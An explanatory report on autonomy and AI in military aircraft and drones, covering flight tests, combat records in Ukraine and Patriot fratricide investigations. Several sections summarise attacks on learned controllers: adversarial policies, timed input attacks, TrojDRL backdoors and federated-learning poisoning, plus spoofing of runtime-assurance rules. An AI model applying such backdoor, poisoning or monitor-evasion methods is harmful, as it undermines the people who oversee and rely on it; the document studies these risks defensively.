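In April 2026, an AI agent on the X-62A used an infrared sensor to intercept a T-38 training jet. *AI Flies X-62 VISTA Live-Target Intercepts* (Ryan, 2026) reports that the agent completed 27 intercepts in eight flights. Lockheed Martin, which makes the sensor, said in the article that earlier tests had relied more on simulated target data. The change matters because a real sensor can lose its target or give a slightly wrong position.

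Ryan's account gives the number of completed intercepts, 27, but not the number attempted. Even if every attempt succeeded, the true failure rate would remain very uncertain. If the attempts were independent, a failure rate as high as 10.5 per cent would still produce 27 successes out of 27 one time in twenty. Intercepts on the same flight are not fully independent, because they share the same weather, software and target. If each of the eight flights is counted as a single trial, the figure rises to 31 per cent.

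A photograph in D'Urso (2026), *X-62 VISTA Conducts AI-Controlled Intercepts with IRST Pod*, shows two people leaving for one of the missions, but the caption does not specify which aircraft they flew in. Ryan mentions no jamming or decoys. Air forces have used flares to defeat infrared sensors for decades, so a trial with flares would have been a natural next step.

A second set of flights in the same month tested rules meant to keep an autonomous aircraft within limits its users set. According to the Air Force Test Center, the agent came from a third party rather than the aircraft's main contractor. Such rules are valuable because they don't depend on knowing why the agent is misbehaving. A simple rule predicts the aircraft's path for the next few seconds and takes over if the path crosses a boundary.

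The rule still depends on position data, so spoofing can let the aircraft cross a boundary before the rule takes effect. A separate source of position, such as inertial navigation, which adds up the aircraft's own accelerations, would help the rule as much as the agent.

In July 2026, the Air Force began piloted flights and autonomy tests with more aircraft, a group of modified F-16s that AI agents can fly (Stassis, 2026, *Air Force begins piloted flights, autonomy tests for modified F-16s*). With several aircraft, it could run the repeated trials that eight flights are too few to provide.

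### Orders from the cockpit

An uncrewed wingman has no safety pilot, so a person can intervene only by radio or through limits set before the flight. The US Air Force has tested such control in stages. In October 2025 an F-22 pilot used a tablet to direct an MQ-20, an older General Atomics drone, over Nevada, according to Defense One's *The pilot of an F-22 just controlled a drone wingman in flight* (2025). In a later flight from Edwards Air Force Base in California, an F-22 sent an MQ-20 waypoints and tasks that included a patrol and an engagement with an airborne threat, according to Army Recognition.

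In its first semi-autonomous mission, a YFQ-42A carried out commands from an operator on the ground for more than four hours (Military Times, 2026). The mission tested whether the software would follow orders reliably over a long flight, rather than how well it could fight.

In a test in early October 2026, an F-22 pilot sent what the Air Force called "high-level tactical directives" to one YFQ-44A, the new wingman, and the drone's software turned them into manoeuvres and simulated combat tasks. D'Urso reported that Anduril had already tested the control system on the ground with simulated and real hardware. The participants included the Air Force's developmental testers and the experimental unit that Jensen commands, according to the Taiwanese news report *首次！座艙中直接下達指令 美F-22空中即時指揮YFQ-44A* (曾, 2026).

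The demonstration showed that a pilot's orders can pass through software to a drone in flight. It involved one drone and simulated tasks, which put much less pressure on the pilot than two drones in a real fight would. Nothing in the Air Force's description suggests that anyone jammed the link, and the service gave no figures for delays or for orders that the software misinterpreted. Those figures would show how much time a pilot has to correct a mistake. If an order takes three seconds to arrive and take effect, a drone flying at 250 metres a second travels 750 metres in that time.

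In the November formation flight with Shield AI's Hivemind, each wingman also depended on knowing where the others were. Stassis says the aircraft executed the long-range tactics but gives no score against an opponent, and a formation can execute a tactic as planned and still lose to an enemy who expected it.

### Firing at a target that is not there

The YFQ-42A fired its first missile later that month, but the Air Force did not announce it until around the start of December. *YFQ-42 Vengeance Becomes First CCA to Fire AMRAAM from Internal Weapons Bay* (D'Urso, 2026) reports that the aircraft launched a live AIM-120, a radar-guided air-to-air missile, at a digital target over a range in California. *YFQ-42A Vengeance becomes first CCA to fire air-to-air munition* (Stassis, 2026) adds that the airspace was secluded, so the test did not require the system to tell an enemy from a friend or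 an airliner.

The test could check the operator's command, the link between the aircraft and the missile, and safe release from the internal bay. It could not check whether the missile's own radar would find the target, because the digital target existed only as data. Australia's Ghost Bat and Turkey's Kızılelma had already hit real target drones.

The earlier steps also tested reliability. The aircraft first carried inert weapons, partly to make sure that "operator commands were executed precisely by the platform", according to an Air Force release quoted in *YFQ-42A Vengeance Fires Its First Missile* (Rogoway, 2026). This order is sensible, since testers need to know that a system obeys correct commands before they study false ones. But it leaves open what the aircraft would do if a false track led its operator to give a precise but mistaken command. Rogoway mentions no jamming or deception.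 The Air Force wants at least 500 aircraft of the first two types by 2032, Rogoway reports.

### False readings and altered commands

An attacker can interfere with a controller by falsifying its sensor readings or changing the commands it sends to the aircraft. False readings are often worse, as a simple, untrained controller shows. Suppose a drone should fly along the centre of a corridor but is *x* metres to one side. The controller orders a sideways speed of −*K*(*x* + δ), where *K* sets how strongly it corrects and δ is a false shift in the measured position. The attacker also adds a sideways speed *b* to the command. The drone stops drifting when −*K*(*x* + δ) + *b* = 0, so it ends up at *x* = *b*/*K* − δ.

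| Illustrative case | Final distance from the centre |
|---|---|
| No attack | 0 m |
| Command altered by 5 m/s, *K* = 0.1 per second | 50 m |
| Same attack, stronger correction (*K* = 0.5) | 10 m |
| Position reading false by 300 m, *K* = 0.1 | 300 m |
| Same attack, stronger correction (*K* = 0.5) | 300 m |
| Same attack, middle value of three independent position sources | 0 m |

The controller can measure the effect of an altered command and push back. It cannot push back against a false reading, because it is steering towards the place the reading indicates. Stronger correction does not help, but an independent reading does. (An attacker who replaces the commands entirely, instead of adding to them, simply controls the drone.)

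Trained controllers have no such formula, and a small false reading can cause a large change of action. In *Robust Adversarial Attacks Detection Based on Explainable Deep Reinforcement Learning for UAV Guidance and Planning*, Hickling, Aouf and Spencer (2023) trained a simulated drone to fly through an obstacle course. It completed the course 97 per cent of the time without interference, and 35 per cent of the time when they altered its inputs with a standard evasion attack. They then built two detectors to recognise attacked inputs, the better of which was right 91 per cent of the time.

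Even with that accuracy, a detector that runs continuously could raise frequent false alarms. If it checked ten inputs a second and wrongly flagged 9 per cent of normal ones, it would raise nearly one false alarm a second. Requiring three alarms in a row would cut this to about one every two minutes if the errors were independent, but would delay the warning. The drone also needs a way to respond to a detection, for example by switching to a simpler controller that uses other sensors. How much of the lost performance it would recover therefore cannot be judged from the detector's accuracy alone.

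In *Tactics of Adversarial Attack on Deep Reinforcement Learning Agents*, Lin, Hong and colleagues (2017) attacked programs that play video games. Attacks timed for the moments when a wrong action would do the most harm were as damaging as constant attacks, even though they interfered only a quarter as often. In flight, such moments might include the last seconds before a turn away from a missile. A defence that averages readings over a long period could miss such a brief attack.

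### Training under attack

The most direct defence is to include attacks in training. In *Curriculum-Guided Antifragile Reinforcement Learning for Secure UAV Deconfliction under Observation-Space Attacks*, Deepak Panda and colleagues (2025) gradually increased the strength of false observations while a simulated drone learned to avoid moving obstacles. Under optimised attacks and satellite-navigation spoofing, it earned up to 15 per cent more reward and had over 30 per cent fewer conflicts with obstacles than drones given standard or existing robust training.

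The drop in conflicts is the more meaningful result, because the researchers chose the reward scale. But the drop is relative, so its significance depends on how many conflicts remain. If another method produced ten conflicts in a set of flights, a 30 per cent cut would leave seven. That might be acceptable for a cheap drone over empty land but not for a wingman beside a crewed fighter.

In *Action Robust Reinforcement Learning and Applications in Continuous Control*, Tessler, Efroni and Mannor (2019) trained controllers for simulated robots to withstand altered commands. During training, an adversary sometimes replaced the controller's action or added a disturbance to it. The resulting controllers coped better with disturbances and also performed better without any. In image recognition, by contrast, training against attacks usually lowers accuracy on unaltered images. The controllers may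 have improved because practice in recovering from bad actions also helped them recover from their own mistakes. An attack outside the range used in training could still defeat either kind of defence.

### An opponent who flies strangely

An enemy pilot may be able to mislead a learned controller without touching its sensors or radio links. *Adversarial Policies* (Gleave, Dennis and colleagues, 2020) demonstrates this kind of attack in simulated games. In one game, a two-legged robot tries to run past another to a finishing line. A normal opponent stopped the runner in 47 per cent of games. A new opponent, trained only to beat that runner, won 86 per cent. It never stood up, but lay on the ground in positions that made the runner fall over.

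The runner's observations were accurate throughout, so a sensor check would have found nothing wrong. It failed because it had never encountered an opponent that behaved like this. When the researchers hid the opponent's position from the runner, this attack stopped working, but the runner did worse against normal opponents. The same defence would be of little use in a fighter, which has to respond to enemy aircraft.

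Stronger controllers may also have this problem. *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs* (Wang, Gleave and colleagues, 2023) describes an attacking program that won more than 97 per cent of its games against KataGo, a program that plays the board game Go better than any person. The attacker was a poor player in general, and people could learn to use the same trick. *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?* (Tseng and colleagues, 2024) tested three defences. Some stopped the known attacks, but newly trained attackers beat all of them.

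Air combat differs from these studies in ways that could help the defender. The attackers in the studies practised against the program for a huge number of games, while an enemy pilot might get one attempt. Noise and weather could also disrupt a trick that needs exact positions. But an enemy with a stolen copy of the controller could practise in simulation and then use the trick against the whole fleet. DARPA's 5–0 result is not evidence against such a weakness, because a single pilot in five fights had little chance to find one.

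### Poisoned training and shared learning

An attacker with access to training can plant a backdoor in a controller too. *TrojDRL* (Kiourti, Wardega and colleagues, 2020) showed this with game-playing programs, by tampering with as little as 0.025 per cent of the training data. The programs played normally until a trigger appeared on the screen. To do the same to a wingman that learns in the manufacturer's own simulator, an attacker would first have to get into that simulator, which is much harder than placing images on the internet.

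An enemy has more ways to attack a swarm if its drones learn together. In federated learning, each drone trains on what it has seen and sends the changes in its model's parameters to a computer, which combines them into one shared model. The drones do not have to send their recordings, which saves radio capacity but also means that nobody can inspect them. An enemy who captures one drone, or feeds it misleading scenes, can influence the others through the shared model.

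Suppose nine drones each propose raising a parameter by 0.1, and a captured tenth proposes lowering it by 5. The correct change is 0.1.

| Rule for combining the ten proposals | Resulting change |
|---|---|
| Average of all ten | −0.41 |
| Average after limiting each proposal to between −0.2 and 0.2 | 0.07 |
| Middle value (median) | 0.1 |

*Machine Learning with Adversaries* (Blanchard, El Mhamdi and colleagues, 2017) proves a general version of the result in the first row. If proposals are combined by a simple weighted sum, a single malicious participant can force any result. The median prevents this as long as most participants are honest, but only because the false proposal stands out.

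A patient attacker would keep its proposals within the normal spread. Baruch, Baruch and Goldberg (2019) showed in *A Little Is Enough* that small, coordinated changes could get past defences that look for outliers. By controlling a fifth of the participants, they cut an image classifier's accuracy by 50 per cent. They also planted backdoors without reducing accuracy. They tested image models, not drones. Drones gather more varied data than the participants in such experiments usually do, which would probably make poisoning harder to spot because honest proposals would differ more from one another.

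The simplest protection is to stop the swarm from learning during a mission. Engineers can then test each new model on the ground against trusted examples before any drone uses it. This makes the swarm slower to adapt to the enemy, and false messages about positions or targets remain a danger even when the models do not change.

### Combining flight tests with attacks

The flight tests provide better evidence than the simulations about engines, air and radio links, but weaker evidence about attacks, so neither can replace the other. A fall from 97 to 35 per cent on an obstacle course does not mean that a YFQ-44A would lose the same share of its missions, since it has different sensors, separate flight-control software and a person giving orders. The simulated attackers also often knew the controller in detail and could alter its inputs at will. A clean record in uncontested airspace, meanwhile,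 does not show that a wingman can resist even a crude attack.

The X-62A could combine the two fairly safely. Its earlier tests used simulated information about targets, so engineers could give the AI false tracks in flight while the safety pilots kept accurate instruments. They could fly each engagement without interference, then with an attack, then with the attack and a defence, and record how long the pilots took to notice. Testing an uncrewed wingman would need more caution, because corrupting its position data or blocking its link could also remove the means of stopping it.

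Air forces may already be running such trials in secret. Publishing the details would help an enemy choose an attack, but air forces could still release the number of attempts, how often a person had to intervene and whether the test included interference, without describing any particular weakness.

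## The combat record of loitering munitions and uncrewed wingmen

The war in Ukraine has exposed drones to interference that most flight tests of AI pilots left out. Both armies jam and deceive each other's drones, and both have responded by shifting some of the steering, and more recently some of the target selection, from the pilot to the drone. The war has produced a far larger record than any trial, but most of it comes from armies, manufacturers and governments that have an interest in how that record is perceived.

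### Jamming and the move to terminal guidance

The most common strike drone in the war is the first-person-view (FPV) drone, which a pilot steers by watching live video from its nose camera. *Embracing Drone Diversity* (Kunertova, 2025) describes it as a home-made loitering munition that costs less than 500 dollars. If the drone has no onboard guidance, the pilot needs the radio link until impact. The link is most likely to fail just before then, because hills and buildings block the signal as the drone descends and the target may have its own jammer.

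*Ukraine's Future Vision and Current Capabilities for Waging AI-Enabled Autonomous Warfare*, a 2025 study by the American think tank CSIS, draws on dozens of interviews with manufacturers and Ukrainian officials. It describes Russian jammers that protect a valuable object out to 200 or 300 metres and larger ones that cover wide areas. Ukrainian jammers also interfere with Ukrainian drones, according to the commander of the country's drone forces. Even without jamming, the signal can lag by two or three seconds, during which a truck travelling at 50 kilometres an hour moves 28 to 42 metres.

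With terminal guidance, a drone does not need its link to the pilot in the last part of the flight. The Ukrainian company The Fourth Law sells a camera and small computer that fit on an ordinary FPV drone, for 50 to 100 dollars. The pilot finds a truck in the video and flips a switch, and a red square appears around the truck. One program then follows it from frame to frame while another flies the drone, and a neural network keeps correcting the truck's outline.

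Russia's Molniya, a cheap fixed-wing drone made of foam and plywood, uses a simpler method. According to CSIS's *How Russia Is Building a Sovereign Drone Ecosystem for AI-Driven Autonomy* (2026), the drone's standard software follows a moving shape that stands out from the background, without identifying it. This needs little computing power, but such software would be unable to detect that it had switched from following a rocket launcher to following the truck beside it.

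Onboard guidance went from rare to routine in about two years. In 2024, Ukraine began buying 10,000 AI-assisted drones and built nearly two million drones of all kinds. Rozouvan (2026), in *Ukraine uses more than 10,000 Hornet loitering munitions in Russia strikes*, reported for the defence publisher Janes that by September 2026 Ukraine had used more than 10,000 American-made Hornets in three months. An unnamed defence source told Janes that most of those strikes used AI guidance and targeting. CSIS counts about 2,200 reported Russian launches of the Molniya-2 in September 2025, compared with about 400 of the much more expensive Lancet.

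### Where the operator's control ends

In most of these systems, the last decision the operator has to make is to lock on to a target. Manufacturers told CSIS that one of the most widely used is the VGI-9, which takes over the flight once the pilot locks on. While the link works, the pilot can still make small corrections, such as steering towards a weaker part of a tank's armour. If jamming cuts the link, the drone keeps flying towards the target and the pilot can no longer recall it.

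How long the pilot is cut off depends on where the lock-on happens and where the jamming starts. ZIR, another Ukrainian kit, can lock on from a kilometre away, a distance that a drone flying at 100 kilometres an hour covers in 36 seconds. If the only jammer protects the last 300 metres, the pilot can intervene for about 25 seconds and is cut off for the last 11. If a wide-area jammer breaks the link just after lock-on, the pilot is cut off for all 36 seconds, which is long enough for a civilian car to pull up beside the target.

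The software can also influence which object the pilot's decision applies to. *Ukrainian Drones Use AI to Hit Targets Despite Jamming* (Pavlov and Hunder, 2025) quotes a Ukrainian pilot, call sign Mex, who attacked what appeared to be a Russian tank 20 kilometres away and said the strike would have been impossible without the guidance. Mex said engineers had trained the system on objects such as motorcycles and cars, so it adjusts to a car when the pilot sets a point from two or three kilometres away. This is convenient on an empty road, but on a busy street it could determine which car the drone hits.

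Accounts of the Hornet do not make clear whether a person approves every target or only some of them. *How a kamikaze drone partially operated by AI is attacking Russian convoys* (2026), a France 24 report republished by Modern Ghana, calls the drone partially piloted by AI and describes a red square that marks a potential target. The Janes reference work says the drone can detect, track and engage targets autonomously.

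Ukraine's defence ministry says longer-range drones switch from manual to autonomous control on the final approach, according to Euromaidan Press' *How Ukraine is integrating AI into its long-range drone strike system* (2026). These drones find their way without satellite navigation by comparing roads, rivers and other landmarks with stored satellite images. A year earlier, CSIS found that the Lyutyi, the drone reportedly used in most successful attacks on Russian refineries, was mainly controlled manually on its final approach. The practice may have changed since then, or it may differ between drone types.

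Strike footage does not settle whether AI or a person was steering the munition. A Lancet operator said in an interview that an AI feature called "Ira" takes over in the final approach. But Ukrainian specialists who studied footage the maker had publicised of Lancet strikes on fast Ukrainian sea drones told CSIS that the manoeuvres looked human-steered.

### Hit rates and who reports them

In July 2024 a Ukrainian official told Reuters that most FPV units were hitting their targets 30 to 50 per cent of the time, and new pilots as little as 10 per cent, mainly because of jamming. The official predicted that AI would raise the hit rate to about 80 per cent, according to The Christian Science Monitor. CSIS later reported as fact almost the same improvement, from 10–20 per cent to 70–80 per cent.

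CSIS's figures are best read as informed estimates, because they come from interviews rather than a published count of flights. Soldiers have no obvious reason to overrate a device that fails them, but CSIS's sources also included manufacturers who were selling the technology. The study also describes the gain as three- to fourfold, although its figures imply a range of 3.5 to eight times.

Bohdan, a pilot in Ukraine's 110th Mechanized Brigade, was less enthusiastic. He told Euromaidan Press the AI targeting that his unit had tested was "still raw, unfinished tech" and performed poorly against vehicles moving over uneven ground. The makers of the VGI-9 claim that it hits targets moving at up to 80 kilometres an hour, which could be consistent with his account if they tested it on a smooth road.

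Hit rates are also hard to compare because people count different things. Suppose a unit launches 100 drones. Twenty crash at launch or get lost, and jamming stops another 30 before the pilots can lock on. Of the 50 that lock on, 40 hit the objects their pilots marked, but ten of those objects are decoys. The unit could truthfully report a hit rate of 80 per cent (of drones that locked on), 40 per cent (of drones launched) or 30 per cent (of drones launched, counting only hits on real targets). Terminal guidance directly improves only the step after lock-on, so the first figure makes it look most effective.

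Published videos are an even worse guide, because units choose which ones to post. A brigade that hits with one drone in five can still fill a channel with successful strikes, and its enemy can fill one with footage of wreckage. The Hornet figures, 10,000 launches and a majority of AI-guided strikes, also don't show how many drones hit their intended targets.

Even an honest record of misses would often not show what caused them. When the video freezes two seconds before impact, the pilot may not know whether a jammer, a hill, a bullet or a loose connector caused it. If the link had already failed, nobody saw whether the software lost the target, followed the wrong vehicle, or tracked the right one but hit a cable on the way. Any onboard recording is usually destroyed in the explosion or lost in enemy territory. An army can therefore know that its hit rate has dropped without knowing whether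 the enemy has learned to deceive the weapons' software.

### Decoys and wrong targets

Both armies use inflatable tanks and dummy guns, which according to CSIS confuse both recognition software and human operators. The same study claims that AI counters decoys by noticing details that people miss. Both can be true if the software does well against decoys its developers have seen and badly against new ones, which would explain why Ukrainian engineers keep retraining their models. CSIS does not say how often either happens, so the claim that AI is better than people at spotting decoys remains untested in public.

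When a pilot chooses the target, a decoy only has to fool the pilot. The guidance system will then steer the drone accurately to an inflatable tank, and the unit may record a hit. Additional sensors can help identify decoys. For example, a thermal camera on a reconnaissance drone can show whether a vehicle's engine has run recently. CSIS describes deception with dummies and camouflage, not the optimised printed patterns researchers have tested in laboratories.

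Confusion over civilian vehicles is more dangerous. ZIR's model can identify civilian cars and minivans as well as tanks, which is useful when enemy soldiers drive civilian vehicles to the front, but recognising a minivan does not establish who is inside. Calibre Defence's *Russia's V2U autonomous drone is striking targets in Ukraine* argues that software can readily pick out armour and howitzers because they look distinctive, but would struggle with soldiers' civilian vehicles unless it saw people in uniform get in. On a road that civilians use, a weapon that identifies vehicle types very accurately could still attack the wrong people most of the time.

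### European munitions in trials and at the front

Since 2025, reporters have obtained unusually specific accounts of failures in two German munitions. The Virtus, made by the start-up Stark, missed its target in all four strike attempts in trials with British and German forces, according to a Financial Times report that DroneXL (2026) summarises. Two of the misses came at a British Army exercise in Kenya, where a battery caught fire on impact, The Jerusalem Post reported. The other two were in Germany. One drone went out of control and crashed into woodland, according to The Spectator Australia.

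Stark did not deny the crashes, replying that it had "crashed a hundred times" because that is how it tests. Militarnyi's *Drone startup Stark clarifies reports on UK and German army trials* quotes a company statement describing its approach as "disciplined experimentation and rapid iteration". That is a fair defence of a prototype, but less so of a product about to win a large contract.

By December 2025 Germany's most senior officer, Carsten Breuer, was citing hit probabilities above 90 per cent for both the Virtus and its rival, Helsing's HX-2, after tests at a German training ground. A weapon with a true hit rate of 90 per cent would have only a 1 in 10,000 chance of missing four times in a row. Either Stark had fixed serious faults within weeks, or the later tests were much easier. Breuer also represented a customer, since the German armed forces were about to order both weapons. The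 orders, worth roughly 300 million euros for each company, followed in January 2026. In February parliament's budget committee approved the framework agreements but cut their long-term ceiling from 4.3 billion to 2 billion euros.

The HX-2 had meanwhile gone to the front. European Pravda's *Media* (2026) relays a January 2026 Bloomberg report that Ukraine had paused further orders after difficulties in testing, including failed take-offs. Bloomberg cited a German defence ministry presentation of 20 November 2025 and unnamed people. Espreso's *Ukraine suspends orders for Helsing's AI drones following battlefield test setbacks* (2026) identifies the testers as Ukraine's 14th Regiment, a drone unit. Some of the drones lacked their AI components for terminal guidance, mid-course navigation and finding targets by camera, according to The Defense Post's *Ukraine, Germany Pause Further Helsing HX-2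 Drone Orders After Technical Issues*. Three people told Bloomberg that interference near the front had cut the drones off from their operators, a problem those components are meant to solve.

Helsing rejected much of this. It told The Defense Post that Bloomberg had relied on an unverified internal document (*Helsing Disputes Reports Ukraine Paused HX-2 Drone Orders*). In a statement carried by UNN, the company disputed the high rate of failed take-offs, said several Ukrainian units wanted the drone, and called the officially documented hit rate of the first flights "encouraging" (*Ukraine postpones new Helsing drone orders due to testing issues*).

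The German newspaper WELT later reported that the HX-2 had scored five hits in 14 cases, or 36 per cent, citing a Ukrainian document sent to the German defence ministry, according to Militarnyi's *WELT*. With so few flights, the true hit rate could plausibly be anywhere from about 13 to 65 per cent. The reported causes of failure were mostly unstable video, a limited ability to pick up targets, and touch controls that forced operators into risky manoeuvres, rather than Russian air defences. Ukraine receives the drones at German expense and has a reason to press for better ones, while Helsing has a reason to protect its sales.

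When DW visited a Ukrainian HX-2 crew in 2026, the crew again had trouble at launch, although it had chosen a clear day. Helsing told DW that too few of the drones had flown at the front "to allow a fundamental assessment" and that it was adapting them to Russian electronic warfare. The company did not answer a question about the current hit rate.

The known failures in these reports involve batteries, launches, video links, controls and missing parts, and none involves a model that mistook one object for another. That may be because such faults stop a drone before its recognition software can misidentify anything, and because they are easier to see than recognition errors. The reports are therefore good evidence that immature hardware can make an AI weapon fail, but they provide almost no evidence about how well the AI recognises targets.

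### Weapons reported to have chosen their own targets

The best-known claim that a machine attacked people without an operator's decision concerns Turkey's Kargu-2 in Libya. It comes from a short passage by the UN Panel of Experts on Libya (2021), which was investigating breaches of an arms embargo. In 2020, the Tripoli government's forces drove back those of the commander Khalifa Haftar. The panel wrote that combat drones "or the lethal autonomous weapons systems such as the STM Kargu-2" hunted down and "remotely engaged" Haftar's convoys and retreating troops. It added that these weapons "were programmed to attack targets without requiring data connectivity" with an operator, and called this a true "fire, forget and find" capability.

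The passage does not state that a Kargu-2 killed anyone, describe a particular attack, or give evidence of which mode any Kargu-2 was in when it struck. The wording about connectivity would also fit a munition that flies on by itself after an operator has locked it on to a target, although "find" suggests that the panel meant something more. The panel did list the transfer of Kargu-2s to Libya as a breach of the embargo by Turkey. Its account supports the claim that the weapon was in Libya and that one side used such weapons against retreating soldiers, but not the popular version in which a drone is known to have selected and killed a person.

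The drone maker Alexander Kokhanovskyy told New Scientist in 2026 that, in a 2024 test, Ukraine had sent ten quadcopters towards the front near Bakhmut, set to destroy everything they found. Small Wars Journal's *Line Crossed?* (2026) calls the account, if true, the most concrete confirmation yet that a machine autonomously killed a person. According to Tom's Hardware's *Ukraine used 10 AI-controlled Terminator drones to kill Russian soldiers*, people flew other drones over the area afterwards and concluded that the ten had hit "a couple of soldiers, one truck". That accounts for at most three of the drones, and nobody has described what the others did. Kokhanovskyy sells such technology and was speaking at a Ukrainian embassy event.

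In 2025, after dozens of interviews, CSIS wrote that autonomy in the strict sense was "not yet present on the battlefield". The Institute for the Study of War judged in *The Battlefield AI Revolution Is Not Here Yet* (June 2025) that drones with machine learning still needed an operator, for example to identify a target. If Kokhanovskyy's account is right, the test had already taken place when both assessments were published. Well-connected researchers can miss such an event for about two years, so a lack of public reports is poor evidence that nothing has happened.

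CSIS thinks the V2U, a small Russian attack drone, probably selects its own targets. The V2Us that Ukraine recovered in October and November 2025 had an Nvidia computer and a trained recognition model, but no modem or other means of communication. CSIS also cites an incident in May 2025 in which seven V2Us reportedly left their planned route when they detected a group of vehicles and civilians, circled and attacked. However, a person may have directed that attack, since V2Us recovered in June and July 2025 still had mobile-network modems and Ukrainian military intelligence indicates that a pilot can fly the type by video.

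The most detailed case is the attack on Zaporizhzhia on 6 July 2026, when a Molniya drone killed three civilians, including a 19-year-old student, Tetiana Bubynets. *A drone killed three Ukrainians. It was guided entirely by AI* (Kramer, 2026), published in The New York Times, reports that Ukrainian officials and drone experts believe operators programmed the drone to fly to a particular petrol station and select a target there by itself, most likely propane tanks. It hit a wall on its approach and exploded.

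Meduza's *NYT* (2026) sets out the evidence that no pilot was involved. The drones had cameras but no antennas, and none of the group of about six was transmitting. An unencrypted Nvidia minicomputer held terrain images and code that, according to the Ukrainian experts, showed which kinds of object the drone would attack. The code is the most important evidence, because a drone flying to preset coordinates would not need an antenna either, but the public knows of it only through the Ukrainian side. The New York Times photographed the computers in two other drones, and Nvidia confirmed the model. The article did not show the wreckage of the drone that killed the three people.

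If the Ukrainian account is right, people chose to attack a petrol station in a city and the drone failed to reach it, so the deaths did not result from a model mistaking a person for a tank. Better recognition would have helped the drone find the propane. Without a radio link, no operator could see Bubynets running and break off the attack, though an operator might not have done so.

Ukraine has been testing drones that select their own targets in Crimea, according to its former defence minister Mykhailo Fedorov. About seven months before the Zaporizhzhia attack, Pavlov and Hunder reported Ukraine's position that a human must make any decision to strike.

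### The loss of the S-70 Okhotnik

The combat record of uncrewed wingmen consists mostly of one aircraft, a Russian S-70 Okhotnik. The Okhotnik is a stealthy combat drone of more than 20 tonnes, designed to fly with Russia's Su-57 fighter, and Russia is thought to have built only four prototypes. On 5 October 2024, people near the front in eastern Ukraine saw two vapour trails, which usually meant that Russian jets were about to attack. BBC's *Mystery of Russia's secret weapon downed in Ukraine* reports that the lower trail split, a fast object crossed to the other trail, and there was an orange flash. The Okhotnik's wreckage fell near Kostiantynivka, on Ukrainian-held ground 16 to 20 kilometres from the front.

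RBC-Ukraine's *Airplane or drone?* reported that a local official at first credited Ukrainian forces with shooting down the drone. Later footage and analysis suggested that the Russian aircraft flying with it had shot it down. Neither government had commented officially when the BBC published its report. In *Ukraine conflict*, Jennings reported for Janes that unnamed officials had told Russian news channels that the drone malfunctioned on a test flight and its escort shot it down for safety. After the crash, Russia reportedly fired an Iskander ballistic missile at the site, but videos suggest that Ukrainian soldiers had already removed key parts, according to The Independent.

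| Claim | Evidence | Standing |
|---|---|---|
| A Russian aircraft shot down the S-70 | Video of the two aircraft, wreckage, and a British defence ministry assessment | Established for practical purposes |
| The S-70 was armed | Photographs of part of a glide bomb in the wreckage | Established, though an armed flight could still have been a test |
| The escort was an Su-57 | Many reports, and the two types' intended pairing. Jennings could not confirm it from the video | Probable |
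| Russia had lost control of the drone | The British assessment calls it likely, and the unnamed Russian officials' account is compatible with it | Probable |
| Ukrainian jamming caused the loss of control | A suggestion by analysts | A guess |
| The drone's AI failed | No direct evidence | A guess |

The British assessment, reported in Euromaidan Press' *UK intel*, adds that Russia destroyed the drone to keep it out of Ukrainian hands. More dramatic details have weaker support. Kyiv Post cites purported radio intercepts in which Russian controllers ordered the pilot to fire after attempts to regain radio control had failed. Euromaidan Press' *Russia’s S-70 Okhotnik crash casts doubt on Russian claims* reports that commanders first suggested nudging the drone off course with the fighter's wing. If the intercepts are genuine, they confirm that the link had stopped working but don't explain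 why.

Jamming does not fully explain the flight. Designers of large drones normally program them to turn back or circle when the link fails, but this one continued west over the front. Perhaps it had no such routine, or the routine failed, or false navigation signals gave it the wrong position. A mechanical fault in the controls would have looked the same from the ground. One Ukrainian aviation expert suggested that the Su-57 was relaying signals from a ground station, in which case a failure aboard the fighter could also have cut the link.

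An AI failure is possible only if AI controlled something important, and that is in doubt. A Ukrainian defence expert who commented on the wreckage compared the S-70 to a glider with "basic flight capabilities and radio controls". The expert had an interest in belittling a Russian weapon, but Russia has published nothing that shows otherwise. Euromaidan Press' *Ukraine finds US, German, Swiss parts in Russian new stealth drone Okhotnik* says Ukrainian intelligence reported finding American, German and Swiss electronics in the wreck. These parts do not show what the software was doing, and investigators have not released any flight data they may have recovered.

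The escort's pilot had to shoot the drone down to stop it, and could do so only because the crewed aircraft was close enough. According to Jennings, Russia plans for the S-70 to fly ahead of the Su-57 and send back what its sensors detect. The further ahead it flies, the less its escort could do about a similar failure.

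## Investigations of air defence systems that fired on the wrong aircraft

Air defence crews have shot down friendly and civilian aircraft by mistake, whereas the Okhotnik's escort destroyed it deliberately. Official investigators have explained several of these mistakes in far more detail than anyone has explained the loss of the Okhotnik. The automation involved mostly followed rules that engineers had written, and nobody has shown that an enemy tampered with any of it. The investigations are therefore evidence of how crews and automated weapons go wrong together without an attacker's help.

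### A Tornado classified as a missile

The US Army's Patriot system links a radar and a control station to a group of missile launchers. Operators approve each launch in semi-automatic mode, but in automatic mode they can only step in to stop a launch. Hawley, an engineering psychologist at the US Army Research Laboratory, has worked with Patriot since the late 1970s. *Patriot Wars* (Hawley, 2017) traces the automatic mode to Safeguard, a 1970s American system for shooting down nuclear missiles at the edge of space. Patriot operates much lower, in airspace that friendly and civilian aircraft also use.

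On 23 March 2003, early in the invasion of Iraq, a Patriot battery shot down a British Tornado, killing both of its crew. The system had classified the aircraft as an anti-radiation missile, a weapon that homes in on radars. The Patriot crew accepted this classification and believed they were the target. *Machine Failing* (Ding, 2024), a study of software in military accidents, cites a British inquiry that said they had about one minute to decide whether to fire. The US Air Force otherwise controlled Patriot's fire, but the rules let a battery fire in self-defence without asking, so hardly anyone outside the battery could have stopped the launch.

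The Defense Science Board, which advises the Pentagon, reviewed Patriot's performance in 2005 and found that its IFF equipment had worked poorly. The problem had already appeared in training exercises, and the board was "puzzled" that nobody had fixed it. Testers had also found that Patriot could mistake aircraft for anti-radiation missiles, but Ding notes that the Army neither corrected this nor covered it in operators' training. The crew therefore had a minute to question a classification that nobody had told them was unreliable.

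### An F/A-18 and an order to get ready

After losing the Tornado, commanders kept Patriot's launchers on standby. The system could still track targets in automatic mode, but it could not fire until someone made a launcher ready. Commanders apparently wanted a second look at each target.

About a week later, a Patriot system falsely detected an incoming ballistic missile. When several Patriot radars operated close together and followed the same aircraft, their pulses could produce false tracks. The tactical director, an officer at the battalion's command post, believed the missile was real and gave the order "Bring your launchers to ready". According to Hawley, the director only wanted to prepare. But the batteries were in automatic mode, so the first available launcher fired. The interceptor searched for the missile with its own seeker, found a US Navy F/A-18 instead and destroyed it, killing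 the pilot.

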